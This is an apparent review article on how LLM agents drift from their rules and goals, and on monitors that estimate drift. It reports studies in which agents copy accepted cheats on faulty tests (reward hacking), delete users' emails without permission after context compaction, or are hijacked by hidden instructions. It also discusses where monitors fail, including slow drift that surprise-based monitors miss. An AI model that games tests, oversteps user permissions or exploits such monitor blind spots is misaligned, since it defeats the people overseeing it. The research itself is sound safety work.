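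In another test, GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted, and each newer model then continued its transcript for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted in their own runs, generally kept buying the wrong stocks and moved further from the goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a longer test that combined a takeover with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. All the models in the 30-quarter test continued the same transcript, so the ranking might have been different with another transcript.

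Part of the measured drift came from the portfolio that the models inherited. Menon and colleagues score the agent's current holdings, and when the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks. In the longer test, most of the models invested each new quarter's budget correctly but failed to sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. If every quarter brought the same budget and prices never changed, an agent that took over after 40 wrong quarters and invested the next ten correctly would still score 0.8. Keeping the old stocks was a real failure, because the prompt explicitly required the agent to reinvest existing holdings. But much of the score reflects past purchases that nobody has reversed, and an observer that corrects only the agent's next decisions would leave those stocks in the portfolio.

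Some models also continued their past behavior instead of following their current instructions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the most severe cases first. Most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift under continued pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choice of actions helped. The agent can re-sort the whole queue at every step, while a portfolio has to be sold stock by stock.

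Following system prompts well didn't predict resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and apparently nobody has published the same test on models from late 2026.

### The claim of a restoring force

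In October 2025, Dongre and colleagues argued that drift settles at a stable level because something in the conversation, which they call a restoring force, pulls the model back. If they are right, an operator has less to correct, since some of the correction happens without intervention.

One study measured the KL divergence of three open-weight models from GPT-4.1 at each turn in two tasks. In the first, the model has to rewrite a passage as exactly three formal bullet points for eight turns, while the user keeps asking for a more conversational style. The second uses τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, but the model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The τ-bench results therefore measure drift in simulated customers, not in the agents that serve them.

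Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$ by a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the divergence's systematic tendency to rise or fall, $\eta_t$ is noise of size at most $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If $g_t$ pushes large divergences down, the divergence settles around an equilibrium $D^*$. Dongre and colleagues bound its distance from $D^*$ by the sum of two terms, much like the error bound of a disturbance observer. The first is the initial distance, multiplied each turn by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The second is a constant remainder, $(\epsilon - \bar\delta)/(1-\lambda)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the corrections. But the bound fails when $\bar\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the very case in which it is supposed to show that reminders lower the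 equilibrium. The remainder is then negative, so the sum eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

When Dongre and colleagues reminded the models of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, the KL divergence averaged over all turns fell by 6 to 12 percent. Another model, o1, judged how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal, and the scores it gave rose by 16 to 27 percent, from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The replies' similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's barely changed, and it fell slightly for two of the three models. In some cases the divergence climbed again in later turns, so an operator may have to repeat a reminder.

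The evidence for a restoring force is a regression. Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the change in divergence from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

The slope $b$ is negative in every case, so a high divergence tends to fall on the next turn. But this happens even when nothing pulls the divergence back. Suppose that each turn's divergence is an independent draw around a constant mean, $D_t = \mu + e_t$, where $e_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The change is then $e_{t+1} - e_t$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$ and a covariance of $-\sigma^2$ with $D_t$. It follows that

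$$b = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1, \qquad R^2 = \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{correlation} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx -0.71$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains. Someone who rolls a six with a die will usually roll a lower number next, although no force acts on the die. Most of the reported values are close to what independent noise would give:

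| Model | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.69 | its mean |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.89 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | −0.75 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | −0.54 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | −0.89 | 20.4 |
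| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | −0.82 | 17.6 |

(Dongre and colleagues report the correlation of ranks, which for normal noise is −0.69 instead of −0.71.)

A slope of −1 means that the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one. In the recurrence, $\lambda$ equals $1 + b$. The theory requires $\lambda$ to be between 0 and 1, but only one of the six fits meets this requirement. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $\lambda$ would be −1.44. Taken literally, this would make the divergence jump back and forth across the equilibrium, with each jump 44 percent larger than the last.

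The slopes' deviations from −1 probably mean little, because the regressions seem to use very few data points. All six rank correlations are possible with seven points, which would match the seven changes between the eight turns of the rewriting task. With seven points, a slope of −1 and an $R^2$ of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.45. Even a random walk, which has no restoring force, gives a negative slope in most series this short.

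The estimated equilibria are also less consistent than Dongre and colleagues suggest. They report that reminders lowered the equilibrium in every case, but for Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. They also report KL divergence on different scales in different tables. The average for simulated customers is between 5.8 and 6.9 in one table and between 0.25 and 0.53 for a similar comparison in another. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself, which should be close to zero, is variously given as less than 0.05, about 0.7 and 1.8. The direction of a change within one table is therefore more informative than any absolute level.

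The data support the more modest claim that divergence stayed within limits over the few turns that Dongre and colleagues measured, but they don't rule out slow growth over a longer run. The divergence of Llama 3.1 70B scatters by about 4 nats around the fitted line. A steady rise of 0.3 nats per turn would be undetectable amid that much noise over eight turns, but it would add 60 nats over 200 turns.

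A better test for a restoring force is to push an agent away from its reference behavior and see whether it returns. Menon and colleagues in effect did this when they gave models a transcript from an agent that had already drifted. Some models returned to the reference behavior and others moved further from it, so if a restoring force exists, it isn't a general property of language models.

### Rules lost in compaction

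Compaction can also cause drift, by removing something from the context rather than adding to it as messages and transcripts do. Chen tested this with seven models on nine tasks, including the case of the office assistant and the external lawyer. Each session contains a rule, a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule if carried out. A program checks the agent's final tool call for violations, such as a recipient outside the company.

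In Chen's experiments, no model broke a rule while it had the full context. After one compaction, 30 percent of sessions ended in a violation. The rate was zero for GLM-5.1 and 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Without a rule, the overall rate was 47 percent, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary included it. They broke it in none of the 90 sessions where the summary included it and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. A direct test on GLM-5.1 supports this explanation. The model broke the rule in 60 percent of sessions when the summary left it out, but in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a longer context without compaction, though that context was only 5,900 tokens, which is short by current standards.

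Chen also varied the model that writes the summary separately from the model that acts on it. All three tested agents broke the rule in 7 to 13 percent of sessions when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33 to 93 percent when DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it. GLM-5.1 itself reached 53 percent when it worked from another model's summary. An agent's test results therefore depend on its summarizer, and an operator would need to test the agent again before replacing the summarizer.

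*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic context length. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds "don't act until I tell you to". The scaffold compacts the context when it passes 100,000 tokens, and the user then asks the agent to continue. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary kept the user's instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). These rates are close to Chen's results.

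Putting the rule back was less effective here than in Chen's test. When the user restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule, which leaves the agent with a goal that conflicts with the reminder. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary gave the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

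Estimates of how many rules survive compaction differ widely. In a larger test by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17 percent of the rules on average. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Claude Code's own prompt to compact 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for their agents, and 53 percent of the safety rules remained after one round. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 percent of the users' constraints survived the next compaction.

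Much of the difference comes from the methods. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into contexts partly stitched together from separate conversations, so a rule often had little to do with the text around it. Most of their summarizers were also fairly small models. Zerhoudi and colleagues required the summary to be half as long as the original and cut off anything beyond that before counting. The real sessions are the best guide to practice, but their average retention of 81 percent includes many constraints that describe the product. Requests for features disappeared in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for instructions about how to work and 37 percent for instructions about what to leave alone. A developer who tells a coding agent to stay out of certain folders can therefore expect a more than one-in-three chance that the next summary omits the instruction.

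Losing a rule doesn't always change what the agent does. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have made them start.

Compaction can also make an agent worse at its task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes runs in which an agent succeeded, compacts the context partway through and lets a model continue. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, completed 68.5 percent of the tasks, and the average was 56.7 percent. Models that had lost information often repeated earlier work until their budget ran out. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models with context windows of about a million tokens did equally well whether compaction came early or late, perhaps because they could reread their own files.

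Restoring lost rules is simpler than estimating drift. Chen's scaffold copies each rule word for word into the new context after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main test, while agents still completed 99 percent of the permitted actions. Wang and colleagues use a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages in a separate list, which preserved more than 90 percent of them. In multiple-choice questions about what to do next, models then picked the permitted action 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent after ordinary compaction and 50 percent for guessing. Neither method needs a monitor, because the scaffold itself compacts the context and can restore the rules every time.

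### Copying an accepted cheat

An agent's context often includes other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of this work breaks the rules. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told them not to write special code to satisfy the test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7 percent of cases.

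Vaid then put the agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures may exaggerate the effect because the records came from live teammates, so an agent that saw a cheat may also have had a problem that made cheating easy. Vaid therefore also tested agents with planted records. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

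The accepted label seems to work partly as permission. When lone agents with no cheat to copy were told that code counted as accepted once it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such statement. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The agents also learned a method from the code, since most of them copied the cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. If an operator rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it, they may still copy it.

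The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation, but little of it passed to a fresh agent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The weights never changed, so whatever the first agent had picked up was in the conversation.

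Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When a teammate posted a message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if it was labeled as accepted. A disturbance observer assumes that the effect of a correction is roughly known in advance, but here that effect depended on one word in the record.

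### What builds up over time

In these experiments, agents changed course after one compaction, one takeover or one accepted cheat. This fits a response to the context better than slow accumulation. Some effects do grow over time, however:

| Measurement | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against cheating missing from the summary, out of three (Salle and colleagues) | 0.92 after the first compaction | 1.93 by the tenth, 2.65 by the thirtieth |
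| Sessions with a violation (Chen) | 0% without compaction | 78% after four rounds |
| Safety rules that survive (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 53% after one round | 10% after five |
| Agents that cheat in networks of 256 (Vaid) | 11% in the first round after a planted cheat | 30% three rounds later |

In each case, the contexts themselves change more and more. Repeated summarizing loses more rules each time, because a later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out. In Vaid's networks, cheats spread to more and more agents through their neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The figures from Zerhoudi and colleagues reflect severe compression, since five rounds of halving leave only 3 percent of the text. But safety rules also survived less often than some other instructions. After one round, 53 percent of safety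 rules remained, compared with 83 percent of procedures, such as commands to run.

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex displays a warning after compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tries to stop the losses from compounding by compacting only the turns since the last compaction and discarding older compacted text. This keeps recent instructions intact for longer, but anything older than two compactions is lost unless the scaffold stores it elsewhere.

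These experiments don't show whether agents also drift slowly in long runs with an intact context. Menon and colleagues' main tests last 30 to 45 steps, and Vaid's agents make at most 20 tool calls per problem, while a coding agent may take several hundred steps. The evidence so far suggests that an operator should expect deviation to stay fairly constant for a while and then jump. The timing of many jumps is predictable, because they are likely to occur when the scaffold carries out a compaction or handover. For a lost rule, the scaffold could check whether the rule is still in the context instead of estimating drift.

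## Experiments on estimating drift during a run

### What rule checks miss

A scaffold that checks each action against the rules will miss drift if every action is permitted and only the mix of actions changes. In April 2026 Fernandez proved that an operator who sees only the results of such checks cannot tell whether an agent still behaves as it did at approval.

The proof needs only two runs in which every action is permitted, one with the approved mix of actions and one with a different mix. A program that checks actions one at a time reports no violations in either run, so anything the operator calculates from its reports is the same for both. In Fernandez's simulated example, a sending tool's share of the agent's calls rises from 6 percent in the first 50 steps to 38 percent in the last 50.

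Limits on messages per hour are common and would catch this example, so Fernandez's claim that every practical system checks actions one at a time is too strong. But an operator who sets such a limit for every tool has in effect written down the normal mix of actions, which is a statistical reference.

Fernandez's own estimator takes the first 50 steps as its reference and computes a weighted sum of three parts: the divergence between the current and original mix of tools (40 percent), the average risk rating of the tools in use (35 percent), and the change in how deeply the agent delegates work to other agents (25 percent). In 300-step simulations where drift began at step 50, the alarm came 80 steps later when delegation deepened and 206 to 208 steps later when the mix of tools changed. In 1,000-step simulations, which appear to spread the same shift over more steps, the delays grew to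 between 286 and 752 steps. At both lengths, about 80 percent of the shift in tools had happened before the alarm.

This lateness arises partly because the score measures average risk rather than deviation from reference behavior, so a healthy agent also scores above zero. In the example with the sending tool, the approved segment scores 0.15, the drifted segment scores 0.22, and the alarm threshold is 0.20. Fernandez scripted all the drift, left tests of agents with a live language model to future work, and did not measure false alarms.

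### A predictor fitted to healthy runs

The monitor that Dubey described in August 2026 is the published method most similar to a disturbance observer. It predicts each step of a run, measures the prediction error and accumulates it.

At every step, the basic version records 43 numbers in three groups, or channels. Thirty-two summarize the text, and four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The other seven describe the action, including the choice of tool, the time taken, the length of the output and any error. The nominal model is a small recurrent network that predicts each channel's numbers at the next step from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so Dubey fits only the output layer, using only healthy runs. The fitting takes 1.7 seconds.

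The monitor then compares the prediction $\hat x_t$ with the observation $x_t$. It divides each error by $\sigma_i$, the usual size of that error on other healthy runs, and keeps the largest squared value:

$$q_t = \max_i \left(\frac{\hat x_{t,i} - x_{t,i}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

In practice it averages $q_t$ over several random networks. Each channel has its own CUSUM, the running sum of evidence from the theory of detection:

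$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa\big)$$

Here $z$ is $q_t$ relative to its healthy range, and $\kappa$ is an allowance that keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. The alarm depends on the largest of the three sums. Dubey sets the threshold using the highest values in healthy validation runs and the false-alarm budget.

Separate sums matter because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would almost disappear in an average over all 43 numbers. The separate sums contributed more than the choice of predictor did. A conventionally trained network outperformed the random one once Dubey gave it the same three sums.

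Squaring the error removes its sign, and taking the maximum discards most of the remaining detail. The operator learns that the agent's behavior was surprising and in which channel, but not in which direction to correct it. The monitor therefore doesn't give a controller an estimate to subtract, as a disturbance observer would.

The monitor also handles slow drift badly, for much the same reason as a monitor that keeps relearning its baseline. Its predictor starts from the agent's latest real steps, so each error reflects only the latest small change, and the CUSUM does not accumulate errors smaller than its allowance. Dubey reports that slow goal drift evaded every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps, and that only a measure of consistency across the whole run detected it, weakly. Abrupt changes are easier to detect, and most drift in the long-context experiments was abrupt.

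### Injected and natural failures

Dubey tested the monitor and several alternatives on 2,823 runs, 770 of them with real tools. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Dubey injected most of the failures (a changed goal, a loop, a chain of tool errors or corrupted data) in order to know exactly when they began.

In four of the five collections of runs that contained goal changes, the monitor detected 66 to 86 percent of them. It detected 48 to 100 percent of loops and 17 to 100 percent of tool-error chains. In the example runs that Dubey plots, the alarm comes one step after the failure begins. Removing the token-uncertainty channel made no measurable difference, so the method also works with providers that withhold token probabilities.

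Corrupted content was much harder to detect. The monitor caught at most 20 percent of cases where a tool returned the wrong document, and 5 to 50 percent of cases with malformed data. Adding nine measurements, such as how well a result matches the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27 to 58 percent. A wrong but plausible number is still undetectable without an outside source to check it against.

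Accumulating evidence across steps helps more when the run continues longer after a failure starts. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a simpler one that scores each step separately by its distance from healthy behavior. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed the start of a failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. It should therefore be better suited to long coding runs than to most of these test runs.

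The monitor did much worse on failures that had not been injected. Of 30 runs at a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without an answer, three contained invented counts and one mixed up its sources. The monitor caught one of the three runs with invented counts. The chance that it scored a random failed run higher than a random healthy one was between 0.31 and 0.42, where guessing would give 0.5. Even after Dubey recalibrated it at the same temperature, 36 percent of healthy runs set off an alarm. Eleven failures are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, but they don't suggest that success on injected failures carries over to failures that arise on their own.

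A five-line check for whether the final step was empty or only a tool call caught all seven runs that had stopped early. Dubey also wrote programs that recalculate an agent's stated total from the tool results it received and check that it made every required call. On 120 runs, these caught 96 percent of the failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54 percent of the failures and flagged 17 percent of the correct runs. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at these failures, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93 percent, again with no false alarms. They apply only where a program can determine what the answer should contain.

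A second language model can also judge the run. In this role, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy cases. It recognized all 21 goal changes but only 18 percent of the cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught all of those in the same collection. An operator who can run both would therefore gain from combining them. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses deterministic drift checks instead of a judge, because a judge's verdicts can vary.

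### Repair after an alarm

Dubey also tested whether an alarm can lead to a successful correction. For each of 55 failed runs, the scaffold went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and the model continued from there under various instructions. Each recovery rate is an average over three repetitions:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
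| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The control is a second attempt without new information, since a model may succeed on a retry by luck. Only telling the model which check had failed gave a statistically significant improvement over the control after correction for testing five instructions. Across all 120 runs, it raised the success rate from 52 to 73 percent and did not turn any correct run into a failure.

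Agents that received only the name of the check did at least as well as those that received the detailed finding, even though the detailed finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. A disturbance observer has to estimate the size of the deviation because the controller subtracts it. These agents could work out the correction themselves once they knew where to look, so a precise estimate may matter less for correcting an agent than for controlling a motor.

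The programs that recalculate totals triggered these repairs, not the CUSUM monitor. Dubey used the monitor's alarms to trigger repairs in a smaller test of 25 runs with injected failures. All 21 alarms led to a repair attempt, but retries fixed only goal changes, in four of five runs. This test did not control for luck. If a tool is broken, a retry gets the same broken result, so the scaffold can at best stop early. It ended each looping run after 10 steps instead of 30.

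### Why a fixed nominal model fails

An engineer can use one nominal model for many motors of the same type and let the observer compensate for the differences between them. Dubey tried something similar by fitting the monitor to Qwen2.5 and using it on Llama 3.1, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The ranking score was 0.527, close to chance, and 75 percent of healthy runs set off an alarm. After Dubey refitted the monitor to healthy Llama runs, the score rose to 0.885, so Llama's failures were detectable and the poor result came from using Qwen2.5 as the reference.

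Llama can do the job well without behaving like Qwen. Its healthy runs probably differ from Qwen's in wording, length and pace, and the monitor adds these harmless differences to the residual along with the failures. Counting every difference from the nominal model as a disturbance is useful for a motor, but if an observer tried to cancel every difference here, most of its corrections would only make Llama imitate Qwen.

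The nominal model for an agent therefore describes only one deployment. Dubey concludes that the agent's model, temperature, set of tools and response times all have to match. Refitting takes little computing but requires at least 15 runs that somebody has confirmed are healthy. Xie also notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or their inputs adapt to them. After a silent update, the operator doesn't know a refit is due, although a sudden jump in alarms across all runs would strongly suggest it.

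Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of a finished run and decide whether an attacker's hidden instruction took over the agent. They trained five detectors on synthetic runs from one benchmark and tested them on recorded runs from another. The ranking scores were between 0.47 and 0.52. When they trained the same kinds of detector on other tasks from the second benchmark, the scores rose to between 0.74 and 0.996.

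Some detectors had learned artifacts of how the benchmark was made. In the synthetic runs, for example, the text "2026" occurs in 74 percent of healthy training runs and 5 percent of hijacked ones, a difference unrelated to hijacking. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector recognized, its false alarms rose from 19 to 66 percent of healthy runs. Giving an agent a new set of tools could cause the same problem, even if the model stays the same.

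AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set, did transfer. It reached a ranking score of 0.93 on the recorded runs without training on either benchmark. Dubey's checks on totals and required calls also worked unchanged on Llama, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on 10 correct runs. Both methods use the task itself as the reference. References of this kind carried over to new models and data, while those built from past behavior generally had to be rebuilt.

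A detector with a good ranking score can still raise mostly false alarms if drift is rare. One of the detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' study has a ranking score of 0.88 on the benchmark it was trained on. It catches 77 percent of hijacked runs and flags 19 percent of the others. If 20 of 1,000 runs are hijacked, it raises about 15 correct alarms and 188 false ones. At the same hijacking rate, about one in ten of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be correct. Dubey's monitor catches 54 percent of failed runs and flags 17 percent of the others, so if 20 of 1,000 runs failed, it would raise 11 correct alarms and 171 false ones. Almost half of the runs in Dubey's test had failed, which made the monitor's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in a deployment where failure is rare.

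### Comparing a model with itself

A reference that comes from the run itself avoids some of these problems. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) studied "task drift", their term for a model departing from the user's task because of an instruction in outside text, such as a web page or an email. They recorded the model's activations at the last token when it had read only the user's request, and again when it had also read the outside text. A linear classifier then used the difference to decide whether the text contained an instruction.

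The classifier reached ranking scores of at least 0.99 on six open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, including on kinds of attack not in its training data. It also learned to distinguish an instruction from a question occurring naturally in the text. On a harder, private set of about 13,000 examples with longer documents and subtler attacks, the score fell to 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989. This method also needed some recalibration, but its performance dropped much less than that of Dubey's monitor.

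However, the classifier detects that the model has registered an instruction, which is not itself a deviation in behavior. In a related test with a learned distance between activations, Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether or not the model obeyed the hidden instruction. The signal is useful as an early warning, but an agent that reads a poisoned page and ignores the instruction may still trigger it. The comparison also covers only what enters with new text, so it would not reveal that a rule was lost in compaction.

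Later work has used activations to track other properties, such as a model's position on the assistant axis. Dubey cites one study in which classifiers detect concealed deception and another in which they predict from the first round of a run whether the agent will fail. That prediction comes earlier than one based on the agent's visible behavior could. Dubey concedes that activations are the better signal for anyone who has access to them.

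Operators without access to the model's activations can compare the agent's actions under two different contexts, but running both versions at every step takes a lot of compute. *DriftGuard* avoids this at run time by using a trained model to estimate, before the agent acts, how strongly each retrieved memory would cause four kinds of drift. It takes the largest estimate as that memory's risk, neutralizes memories whose risk is above a threshold, and lets the agent continue with the rest. This corrects a likely cause before any deviation appears, whereas an observer has to wait for a residual. The threshold comes from labeled examples and stays fixed during deployment, so it may need to be set again when the model or its tools change.

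### Betting on what has changed

The betting monitors of Zhou and colleagues learn what to measure from the data, whereas most monitors require their designer to decide this in advance. After each observation, the monitor estimates when the data changed, trains a classifier to tell earlier observations from later ones, and bets on the classifier's prediction for the next observation.

One version works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. Zhou and colleagues tested both on three kinds of data:

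- In restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned the atmosphere from 52 to 88 percent. The monitor with questions was fastest, and only slightly slower than one that knew the true change.
- In bird photographs, they raised the share with yellow bills from 17 to 64 percent, or with white crowns from 30 to 95 percent. A combination of the two versions was fastest.
- In the clinical notes, embeddings and the combination were fastest at detecting the update to the AI system, probably because it changed the notes in many ways at once.

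A fixed monitor was slow to detect the change even though its designers knew in advance what it would be. It was slow because they had described the atmosphere of a restaurant in words, and their description matched the embeddings poorly.

The questions are also useful after the alarm. In one stream of clinical notes, the share of edits in which doctors removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91 to 68 percent after the update. An operator learns far more from this than from a rising CUSUM, although the question may describe a side effect of the change rather than its cause. When the change involved white crowns, for example, the monitor's question was sometimes about dark heads instead.

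The monitor places no bets for the first 30 observations, or 75 for the clinical notes, and everything in that period should be healthy. An agent that works for 200 steps is therefore unprotected for a large part of its run. The version with questions cost a median of $1.64 to $13.59 per stream of a few hundred observations, so it is better suited to comparing many runs over weeks than to correcting a single run.

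### Simulated drift

Some of the most striking figures on drift come from simulations in which no agent ran. *Agent Drift* (January 2026) combines twelve measures of answer consistency, tool use, coordination between agents and the limits of normal behavior into a stability index between 0 and 1. It reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 percent in drifting systems, and three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5 percent. The limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation periods of 18 months, but according to the methods section these were also simulated.

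The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the twelve measures is how often people have to intervene. Systems with a low index will tend to have more interventions by definition, but *Agent Drift* presents a threefold rise in interventions as a consequence of drift.

The index has another weakness, which follows from its weights and alarm threshold. Tool use makes up 25 percent of the index, and the alarm sounds only when the index is below 0.75. If all three measures of tool use fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the alarm would not sound. Averaging hides a severe change in one area, which is why Dubey takes the largest of the separate sums.

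*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a reference for agents in banks called the "Golden Path", which is the average embedding of the reasoning an agent writes down in its approved runs. The riskiest agents need at least 500 such runs. A monitor compares the reference with the average from the agent's latest 100 runs. In a July 2026 test, the researchers used random vectors as embeddings and added enough drift to exceed the alarm threshold by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3. The monitor cleared all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven drifting ones, but this setup made a perfect result almost certain.

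Their warning about calibration is more valuable, because it depends on arithmetic and not on how realistic the vectors are. An operator might set the threshold by splitting the 500 approved runs into halves and measuring how far apart the two averages are. The random variation in that distance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{250} = 0.008$$

In operation, the monitor compares 500 runs with only 100, which gives

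$$\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{100} = 0.012$$

The healthy distance is therefore about 50 percent larger than the calibration suggests, and Narayanan and Nagaraj found that roughly 90 percent of their riskiest healthy agents would set off an alarm. Calibrating with the same sample sizes as in operation solves the problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj also require the bank to suspend an agent whenever the provider changes the model, and to build a new reference before the agent resumes. This is a stricter form of the recalibration that Dubey found necessary, and it works only for updates the bank can detect.

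A simulation can show that a program recovers the drift its designer put in, but not how often real agents drift, whether their measurements change in the assumed way, or how much healthy agents vary. For example, Dubey simulated a judge assumed to detect 90 percent of failures and found that calling it only on suspicious steps preserved 82 percent of the detection that judging every step would achieve. When Dubey substituted the error rates of the real Gemini judge, the figure fell to 43 percent.

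### How the estimators compare

The detection figures below come from different tasks and kinds of failure, so they can't be ranked against each other. The false-alarm and transfer columns matter most to an operator who wants to correct an agent automatically, because every false alarm would interrupt a healthy run.

| Estimator | Reference | Access needed | Cost per step | False alarms | Detection | Transfer |
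|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez | The agent's first 50 steps | Tool calls and delegation depth | Simple counting | Not measured | Scripted drift, after 80 to 208 steps in the 300-step simulations | New snapshot for each run |
| Dubey, CUSUM monitor | Predictor fitted to healthy runs | Log of each step | Under 1 millisecond | 17% of correct runs | 54% of failures; 66–86% of injected goal changes in four of five collections | Near chance on another model until refitted |
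| Dubey, checks on totals and calls | What the task requires | Tool results and final answer | No model call | 0 of 63 correct runs | 96% of failures | Worked unchanged on another model |
| AlignmentCheck, tested by Abbasi and colleagues | The user's request | Request and actions | One model call | 17% of healthy runs | 90% of hijacked runs | Worked without training |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | The same model before it reads outside text | Activations | Extra model pass for each text | Depends on the threshold | Ranking score of at least 0.99 | 0.934 on harder data, 0.989 after retraining |
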